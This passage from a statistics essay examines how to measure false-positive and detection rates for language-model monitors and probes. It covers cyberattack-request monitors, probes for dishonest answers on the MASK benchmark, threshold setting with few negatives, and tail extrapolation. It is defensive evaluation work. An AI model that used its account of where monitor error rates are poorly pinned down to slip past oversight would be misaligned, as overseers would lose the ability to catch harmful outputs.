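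The same method gives sizes for the other sets, and not all of them agree with the appendix:

| Data set | Size that fits the percentages | Size listed |
|---|---|---|
| Hard negatives, single prompts | 149 | – |
| Hard negatives, multi-turn | 61 | 320 with the attacks below |
| Attacks, multi-turn | 259 | 320 with the hard negatives above |
| Attacks, single prompts | 431 | 918 |
| Attacks, very long prompts | 231 | 1,718 |
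| Everyday traffic, very long prompts | 812 | 812 |

One FPR for single-prompt hard negatives, 7.04%, does not match any whole number of false positives out of 149 examples. It would match 10 out of 142, so the probe it belongs to, which was trained separately on very long prompts, may have been tested on slightly fewer examples. Intervals for long attacks calculated from the listed sizes would be less than half as wide as they should be.

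In a second table, with thresholds that put more emphasis on avoiding false positives, three probes have an FPR of "0.00%" on the multi-turn hard negatives. That set has only 61 conversations, so the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0% to 5.9%. Two probes have the same "0.00%" on everyday traffic in very long prompts, but that set has 812 examples, so the upper limit is 0.45%. The printed percentages are identical, although the first result is compatible with a false alarm in every 17 cases and the second with at most one in about 220.

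Small differences in the multi-turn column are therefore uninformative. A probe with an FPR of 1.64% flagged one of the 61 conversations, only one more than a probe with an FPR of 0.00%, and the confidence interval for its rate extends to 8.8%. Large differences can still be real, as with the prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, which flagged 12 of the 61 conversations. If a probe flagged none, all 12 disagreements favour the probe, and McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.0005.

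The data are much better for everyday short prompts, where the appendix lists 33,132 test examples. This count cannot be checked from the percentages, which would fit any set that large. If it is right, an FPR of 0.05% corresponds to about 17 false positives, with an interval of 0.03% to 0.08%. Kramár and colleagues could therefore have set a threshold for a 0.1% FPR with reasonable precision on this kind of traffic, but not on hard negatives, the harmless requests most likely to set off a monitor for cyberattacks.

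### A weighted error instead of a cut-off

Kramár and colleagues sometimes used a metric with hard limits on FPRs, but found it "too confusing due to discontinuities". With 61 negatives, such jumps are unavoidable. If a probe's FPR has to stay below 5%, three false positives (4.92%) pass and four (6.56%) fail, so a single conversation can decide whether a threshold is allowed. Raising the threshold above that conversation's score may also lose many detections.

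They instead use a weighted error, with weights of 50 for each FPR on everyday traffic, 2 for each FPR on hard negatives and 5 for each miss rate. One extra false positive then raises this error slightly instead of disqualifying the threshold.

The printed results do not quite follow this formula. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the nine error rates and the stated weights give a test error of 3.1%, but the table lists 2.04%. Giving the five attack data sets together the weight that the formula would give to two data sets reproduces the printed figures, within rounding. The everyday traffic then has 88% of the total weight, the attacks 9% and the hard negatives under 4%.

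With these weights, one more false positive among the 61 conversations raises the test error by only 0.03 percentage points. If the true FPR on them were 5.9% instead of zero, the error would rise by 0.1 points. The metric is less sensitive to the smallest data set mainly because it gives that data set so little weight.

The probe selected for further study has an overall test error of 2.64%, which is still subject to sampling error. Adding up the binomial variances of the nine rates gives a standard error of about 0.2 points. Around 70% of the variance comes from the 812 long prompts. The probe flagged 10 of these, a rate with an exact interval of 0.6% to 2.3%. The standard error leaves out the variation between training seeds discussed in the previous section.

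The probe from AlphaEvolve has a test error of 2.53%, which is 0.11 points below the selected probe's and well within the noise. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error is 0.60 points below the selected probe's, a little over two standard errors if the errors are independent. That fits the paper's claim that the best probes are comparable to prompted models at a tiny fraction of the cost. The main table does not support the claim in the text that one variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models. The variant's test error is 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

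Another drawback of a weighted error is that the ranking depends on the weights. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest test error in the main table. When Kramár and colleagues reduce the stated weight on missed attacks from 5 to 1, Gemini drops to eighth place, with an error of 1.32% against 0.87% for the best probe. Neither error measures the share of attacks a probe would catch at a false-alarm rate an operator could accept. The separate FPRs and miss rates in the tables are more useful for that, and readers can put an interval on each one if they know its denominator.

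### Average gains of a few points

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied how best to train a probe with only a few positive examples. They compared training on equal numbers of positives and negatives with training on the same few positives and many more negatives. In one task, the probes had to detect spam emails. In the other, they had to detect dishonest answers on MASK, a benchmark that pressures a language model to contradict what it believes.

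The table shows the average effect of the extra negatives on AUROC and on the TPR at a 1% FPR for the five probes with the highest AUROC. The SMS messages test whether probes trained on emails also work on a different kind of spam.

| Test data | Training positives | Change in AUROC | Change in TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
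| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| SMS messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| SMS messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The checking procedure fails at its first step here because the paper does not give the sizes of its test sets, only that each has equal numbers of positives and negatives. It does report the number of training negatives, 1,750 for the emails and 340 for MASK, but these do not determine the test-set sizes. Readers cannot work out the sizes from the percentages either, because each percentage is an average over several probes, training-set sizes and random seeds.

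A reader can still work out what different sizes would imply:

| Negatives in the test set | False positives allowed at 1% | 95% range of true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.05% to 7.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 0.24% to 5.4% |
| 340 | 3 | 0.32% to 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.55% to 1.8% |

With 50 negatives, the true FPR would average 2%, so the reported gain would apply to a looser threshold than the one stated. The label "1% FPR" would be fairly accurate with 1,000 negatives.

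Whether a gain could be due to chance also depends on the number of positives in the test set. An increase of 0.034 is three or four more detections per 100 positives. Suppose the thresholds are fixed and two probes disagree on 20% of positives. The formula for paired comparisons then shows that a single test would need about 1,350 positives for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.034, and about 180 for 0.093. Errors in the thresholds would increase both numbers.

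Each result is averaged over ten seeds, each of which splits the data into training and test sets differently. This reduces the error from an unlucky split or an unlucky choice of training positives. But the ten test sets come from the same pool and may overlap heavily, so they are not ten independent tests. If the pool contains a few unusual negatives that favour one training method, they can affect the results for many seeds. Averaging over five probes helps less, since all five run on the same examples.

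If Tyagi and Heimersheim picked those five probes by their AUROC after training with extra negatives, the selection would favour probes for which that method happened to do well on the test data. Ranking the probes by average AUROC over both methods would avoid this.

Disagreements between AUROC and TPR offer some evidence about the noise. On MASK, the gain in AUROC nearly disappears when there are more training positives, while the gain in TPR rises slightly, from 0.034 to 0.041. On SMS messages with 1–10 training positives, AUROC improves and TPR gets worse. Both disagreements could be real, because the two metrics measure different parts of the ROC curve, but one would also expect them if the changes in TPR had errors of a few percentage points. Tyagi and Heimersheim call the SMS results inconclusive.

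The paper's conclusion that extra negatives help when positives are very scarce is plausible, and the improvement in AUROC on both main tasks supports it best. The 0.093 gain in TPR on emails also supports it and is large enough that a moderately sized test set could have detected it. Without the size of the test set and an interval for the difference, the 0.034 gain on MASK is not convincing evidence of an improvement at a 1% FPR. If the test set has enough negatives, a paired bootstrap that resamples the test examples and keeps each example's scores from all seeds together would provide that interval.

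## What to do when there are too few negatives

With only 200 negatives, an evaluator can't estimate a detector's TPR at a 0.1% FPR without collecting more data or making an assumption about scores higher than any in the sample. The main options differ in what they assume and what the evaluator can then claim:

| Option | Main assumption | What the evaluator can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Treat unlabelled traffic as negative | Very little of it is positive | The threshold's FPR is about 0.1% or lower |
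| Add traffic and review the top scores by hand | Reviewers label correctly | The TPR at a 0.1% FPR on that traffic |
| Report the TPR at a 1% or 5% FPR | The negatives are a random sample | Performance at a looser threshold |
| Report the partial area under the ROC curve | The negatives are a random sample | The average TPR over a range of FPRs |
| Fit a model to the highest scores | The model holds beyond the data | A TPR at a 0.1% FPR, if the model is right |
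| Report a bound | The negatives are a random sample | The FPR at the threshold used is below 1.5% |

### Adding negatives from ordinary traffic

An operator who runs a language model has plenty of ordinary traffic, and scoring it with a probe takes little compute. If the property being detected is rare, nearly all of this traffic is negative. But the traffic is unlabelled, and the few positives hidden in it tend to have the highest scores.

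Suppose an evaluator treats 100,000 conversations as negatives and sets the threshold so that 100 of them (0.1%) score above it. If 0.1% of the conversations are really positive, a good detector could fill nearly all of those 100 places with real cases. With π for the prevalence, the share of traffic above the threshold is

flagged share = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR.

The TPR cannot exceed the share of traffic flagged divided by π, the share of traffic that is positive. If 1% of traffic is positive, a threshold that flags 0.1% of all traffic can catch at most 10% of positives.

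The next table shows the effect when 0.1% of traffic is positive, for two detectors with normally distributed scores. The first detector is from the worked example in the planning section, where the class means are 3 standard deviations apart.

| Distance between means | TPR at a true 0.1% FPR | FPR of the threshold from unlabelled traffic | TPR at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46% | 0.06% | 40% |
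| 5 | 97% | 0.01% | 90% |

The better detector's FPR is a tenth of what was intended, because hidden positives fill most of the places above its threshold.

In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) found on nine data sets that hidden positives in the calibration data usually pushed the FPR below its target and reduced the number of detections. Hidden positives with low scores could raise the FPR instead, but a bound that Bashari and colleagues prove implies that the increase is tiny when positives are rare. With one hidden positive per 1,000 negatives and a target of 0.1%, the FPR could rise to at most 0.1001%.

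Deleting the highest scores without looking at them is a poor remedy, because it also deletes real negatives. If the evaluator in the worked example deleted the top 100 of the 100,000 conversations and then set the threshold on the rest, its true FPR would be 0.15%. Bashari and colleagues also found that this kind of deletion can raise the FPR above its target.

### Checking the highest scores by hand

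It is safer to label the highest-scoring conversations by hand and remove only the real positives. The evaluator can start at the top and stop at the negative that sets the threshold. In the worked example, the top 0.146% of the 100,000 conversations (146 conversations) contains about 100 negatives and 46 positives, so roughly 150 reviews are enough. The other conversations can stay unlabelled because they only affect the total number of negatives, which is close to 100,000 in any case.

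Bashari and colleagues propose a similar method for a fixed labelling budget, such as 50 examples. The reviewer labels the 50 highest-scoring examples and removes the confirmed positives. If positives remain among the lower-scoring examples, the threshold is still somewhat too high, but the method avoids most of the damage done by deleting high-scoring examples without labelling them.

When there are too many conversations above the threshold to review, the evaluator can review a random sample and weight the results. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of a million conversations:

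| Rank by score | Reviewed | Negatives found | Weight | Estimated negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 500 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| 501–2,000 | 150 | 120 | 10 | 1,200 |

The estimated FPR is 1,500 in a million, or 0.15%, with a 95% interval of about 0.14% to 0.16%. Of the 650 reviewed conversations, 420 were negative, so without the weights the evaluator would put the FPR at 0.13%. That figure is too low because the reviewer checked a larger share of the top 500, where positives are more common.

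Estimating the TPR from the same traffic would also require reviewing unflagged conversations, as with the transcript scanners. An evaluator with a separate, representative set of positives can measure the TPR on that set instead.

A representative set of positives also allows a correction without any manual review, if the prevalence is known. Kumagai and colleagues rearrange the equation for the flagged share to give

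FPR = (flagged share − π × TPR) / (1 − π).

In the worked example, 0.146% of traffic scores above the correct threshold. Subtracting the prevalence times the detection rate (0.1% × 46%) leaves an FPR of 0.1%. An evaluator who believed the prevalence was 0.2% would get 0.05%, and one who believed it was 0.32% would get a negative estimate. Kumagai and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. The correction works well when positives make up a small part of what the detector flags. At strict thresholds, they often make up a large part, and the prevalence of a rare behaviour is seldom known to within a factor of two. In such cases, reviewing 150 conversations is the better choice.

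### A precise rate for the wrong population

Ordinary traffic consists mostly of easy negatives, so an FPR measured on it can be precise but far too low for traffic with more hard negatives. Suppose a monitor for cyberattacks flags 0.05% of everyday conversations and 5% of legitimate security questions. If one conversation in 1,000 is a security question, the overall FPR is 0.055%. At a security company where such questions make up 20% of conversations, it is 1.04%, about 19 times as high. Sampling more ordinary traffic would narrow the interval around 0.055% without bringing the estimate closer to the company's rate.

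The evaluator can instead measure the FPR on each kind of negative and weight the results by their expected shares in use. The kind with the fewest test examples then often determines the uncertainty. With no false positives in 61 hard negatives, the one-sided 95% upper bound for that group is 4.8%. If hard negatives make up 20% of conversations in use, the overall FPR could be almost 1% even if the monitor flagged no other negatives. Showing that hard negatives contribute less than 0.1 percentage points would take about 600 of them without a false positive.

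The candidates that are easiest to label may contain no informative negatives. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) ran a detector that looks for the effects of economic announcements in stock-market futures prices on three sets of dates, and checked its detections against official calendars. None of the detections were false on the US central bank's meeting dates, compared with 9% on the first Friday of each month and 82% on business days 6 to 16. The detector flagged about 35% of the business days that had no announcement, but an evaluator could not have measured this rate on the meeting dates, because all of them had announcements. An evaluator who averaged the precision on the meeting dates and Fridays would have predicted 95.5% for business days 6 to 16, where the actual figure was 18.3%.

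Estimates of rare behaviour in language models have the same problem. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often prompts cause twelve models to use extreme amounts of computing resources, and its estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts.

### Reporting a less strict operating point

If no more negatives are available, the evaluator can report the TPR at a higher FPR that the data can support. As calculated earlier, a threshold set for 5% on 200 negatives has a true FPR between 2.8% and 9.0% in 95% of samples. For a 1% target, the range is 0.3% to 3.6%.

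A detector's TPR at a 5% FPR may be a poor guide to its TPR at 0.1%, because ROC curves can cross. Suppose two detectors both have a TPR of 64% at a 5% FPR, and both give negatives normally distributed scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The positives' scores are also normally distributed, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for the first detector, and mean 2.36 and standard deviation 2 for the second. At a 0.1% FPR, the first detector catches 14% of positives and the second catches 36%, even though the first has the higher AUROC (0.92 compared with 0.85).

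The *partial AUROC* is the area under the ROC curve between two FPRs, usually zero and some upper limit e. Dividing it by e gives the average TPR over that range. Kumagai and colleagues point out that this average is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a negative drawn at random from the highest-scoring fraction e of negatives. In the worked example, the average TPR between 0% and 1% FPR is 63%, while the TPR at 1% is 75%.

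In 1989, the statistician Donna McClish proposed a standardized version. With A for the partial area between 0 and e, it is

½ × (1 + (A − e²/2) / (e − e²/2)).

The standardized value is 0.5 for a detector that scores at random (A = e²/2) and 1 for a perfect one (A = e). *omicsNPC*, a paper on combining different kinds of biological data, uses this version because readers can interpret it like an ordinary AUROC. scikit-learn's AUROC function also returns it when the user sets a maximum FPR. In the worked example, the standardized value is 0.81, which is easy to mistake for a good ordinary AUROC, but the detector's ordinary AUROC is 0.983.

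Because the partial AUROC averages over many thresholds, one might expect it to be more stable than the TPR at a single FPR. Whether it is depends on which FPR. Write R(u) for the TPR at an FPR of u. In large samples, the variance that the negatives contribute to the average TPR is about

M / (e × n0),

where M is the average of (R(e) − R(u))² for u between 0 and e. For the TPR at e itself, (s × e)² replaces M, where s is the slope of the ROC curve at e. The table gives standard errors for the worked example with 200 positives and 1,000 negatives, in percentage points.

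| Measure | True value | Error from positives | Error from negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 46% | 3.5 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| Average TPR from 0% to 1% FPR | 63% | 2.9 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 75% | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

The partial AUROC is about twice as stable as the TPR at a 0.1% false-positive rate, but less stable than the TPR at 1%. The TPR at 1% depends on roughly the tenth-highest negative score, while the partial AUROC also depends on the few highest, which vary most. McClish's version has a standard error of only 0.030 because its formula roughly halves the noise, but it also roughly halves every difference between detectors.

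McClish's example fits this calculation. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, McClish compared CT scan readings made with and without the patient's clinical history. The difference was significant at a 10% FPR but not over the range from 0% to 10%. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas can lack power and depend strongly on the chosen range. The evaluator should therefore choose the range in advance. With 1,000 negatives, a range of 0% to 0.1% would not help, because the result would depend on a single negative.

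### Extrapolating from the scores below the threshold

A tail model estimates the threshold for a 0.1% FPR from lower scores, which are more common. The simplest is the normal model, which sets the threshold at the negatives' mean plus 3.09 standard deviations. If the scores really are normal, 200 negatives give a threshold whose true FPR is between about 0.03% and 0.29% in 95% of samples. Setting the threshold at the highest of the 200 scores instead gives a range of 0.013% to 1.8%.

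Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a more flexible model. For many distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high cut-off approximately follow a *generalized Pareto distribution*. The evaluator fits it as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off u below the threshold of interest, such as the 90th percentile of the negatives' scores. Let ζ be the share of negatives above it, here 10%.
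2. Subtract u from each score above it to get the excesses.
3. Fit the distribution to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood. It gives the chance of an excess greater than y as (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), where σ is the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a heavy tail and a negative ξ means that scores have an upper limit. At ξ = 0, the chance is exp(−y/σ), an exponential distribution.
4. For a target FPR of a, set the threshold at u + (σ/ξ) × ((ζ/a)^ξ − 1), or at u + σ × ln(ζ/a) if ξ = 0.
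5. Repeat with other values of u. If the threshold changes a lot, the model does not fit well enough to extrapolate.

With 200 negatives, only 20 are above the 90th percentile, u. An estimate of ξ from 20 excesses has a standard error of about 0.22 if the true value is 0. Raising ξ from 0 to 0.22 moves the threshold for a 0.1% FPR from 4.6σ above u to about 8σ above it. Some evaluators therefore fix ξ at 0 and estimate only σ, as the average excess. Even then, if the scores are normal, the true FPR at the resulting threshold could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.001% to about 0.5%.

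For each model, the next table gives the true FPR of a threshold intended for 0.1%, assuming the evaluator had unlimited data to fit the model. This removes sampling error, so any difference from 0.1% comes from the model having the wrong shape.

| True distribution of negative scores | Normal model | Exponential tail above the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.10% | 0.03% |
| t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom | 0.52% | 0.16% |
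| Normal, plus 0.5% hard negatives centred 4 standard deviations higher | 0.45% | 0.26% |

The t distribution is close to normal in the middle but has heavier tails. Even with the variance matched, a threshold set from the normal model lets through five times as many false positives as intended. In the last row, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing none of the hard negatives. The scores in such a sample are normally distributed, so the fit looks good, but the true FPR is even further from the target.

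### How well extrapolation has worked

Pugh, Fosdick and colleagues (2024) tested these models on COVID-19 antibody tests in *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity*, aiming for an FPR of 0.5% and fixing ξ at 0. In simulations based on one test, with 200 negatives, the normal model set the cut-off 1.70 units too low on average, compared with 0.37 for the highest observed scores and 0.02 for the exponential tail. On the real data for this test, the methods gave cut-offs from 1.8 to 4.6. For a second test, whose negatives had a sparser upper tail, every method set the cut-off too low. The exponential tail above the 90th percentile was more biased than the highest scores, although its typical error was smaller.

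Pugh and colleagues also tried using a tail model only when the scores failed a normality test, but this did not improve the results. On the real data, a lognormal model gave a cut-off with a measured FPR of 2.2% and a TPR of 63%, while the exponential tail gave one with a measured FPR of 0.7% and a TPR of 27%. The choice of tail model can therefore matter more than sampling error in the TPR.

Asadi (2026), in *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass*, fitted generalized Pareto tails to an anomaly detector's scores on seven data sets, and measured the FPR on held-out negatives:

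| Data set | FPR with a 1% target | FPR with a 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|
| KDD-http | 0.96% | 0.01% |
| KDD-smtp | 1.06% | 0.07% |
| Mammography | 1.08% | 0.16% |
| Shuttle | 1.14% | 0.09% |
| Pendigits | 1.12% | 0.16% |
| Satellite | 1.78% | 0.38% |
| Optdigits | 4.13% | 1.21% |

Asadi attributes the large errors on Satellite and Optdigits to the detector's difficulty with data that have many features. Another likely cause is that the tail was fitted to scores from the detector's own training data, which tend to be lower than scores on new negatives. Every data set had about 3,000 or more training negatives, so a 0.1% target was still within the range of the data. Asadi did not test targets below one in n0.

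Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, aim below that limit, but for missed positives instead of false positives. They show that methods based only on the ranking of scores, such as the Neyman-Pearson algorithm, cannot give a useful guarantee there. Their alternative rules out heavy tails (ξ above 0), and they acknowledge that its assumptions are difficult or impossible to verify. It is also sensitive to labelling errors, because it starts from the most extreme score in the class. The data sets in their main comparison have at most 492 positives, too few to confirm a miss rate below one in 492.

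*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for language models. They estimated the probability that each of many prompts would make a model produce a harmful output. They transformed these probabilities into scores and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of prompts above each. One of their tests, which closely resembles estimating a low FPR, uses a sample of m prompts to predict the share of prompts above a fixed cut-off when the true share is below one in m. For samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, the typical prediction was wrong by a factor of six or seven, compared with 2,000 or more when they fitted a normal distribution to the same scores.

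That is a large improvement, but an FPR of 0.1% that might really be 0.6% is not a sound basis for setting a threshold. The prompts also came from automated generators, so each sample resembled the larger set it was meant to predict. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to toxic prompts from real users, to predict the highest probability of a response beginning with an offensive word in a larger set of prompts. The prediction was too low for all eleven models they tested. For a detector, underestimating the highest scores among negatives would set the threshold too low and let through too many false positives. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method underestimates when the sample is missing a rare, high-scoring kind of input, as in the hard-negative example above.

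Another approach is to make rare events more common deliberately, then correct the estimate for the increase. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by steering a model towards harmful outputs, and estimates probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The correction requires the probability of each output under both the original and the steered model. An evaluator could similarly write harmless texts designed to set off a detector, but would rarely know how often real users write such texts.

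These methods also make systematic errors. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating the probability that small language models output a particular rare word or symbol. Methods that searched for inputs producing that output often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombined parts of the models' activations tended to overestimate. Which method ranked best depended on how heavily the comparison penalized underestimates. An evaluator who has to guarantee a low FPR should prefer a method that tends to overestimate it.

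### When to report only a bound

An evaluator can check a tail model if a large set of negatives exists for the same detector. With 100,000 ordinary conversations, for example, the evaluator could draw many samples of 200, fit the model to each, and measure the FPR of each resulting threshold on the remaining conversations. The spread of those FPRs shows how far the model can be trusted on ordinary conversations, but not on hard negatives, whose scores may have a different tail.

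If an evaluator cannot get more negatives from the relevant population, and nobody has checked a tail model on that population, the evaluator can honestly report only an upper bound on a very low FPR. With no false positives among 200 negatives, they can report that the FPR at the chosen threshold is below 1.5% with 95% confidence, and give the TPR at that threshold with its own interval. Calling this result "TPR at 0.1% FPR" would overstate the evidence. If the 200 negatives are much easier than those the detector will encounter in use, the 1.5% bound applies only to easy negatives.
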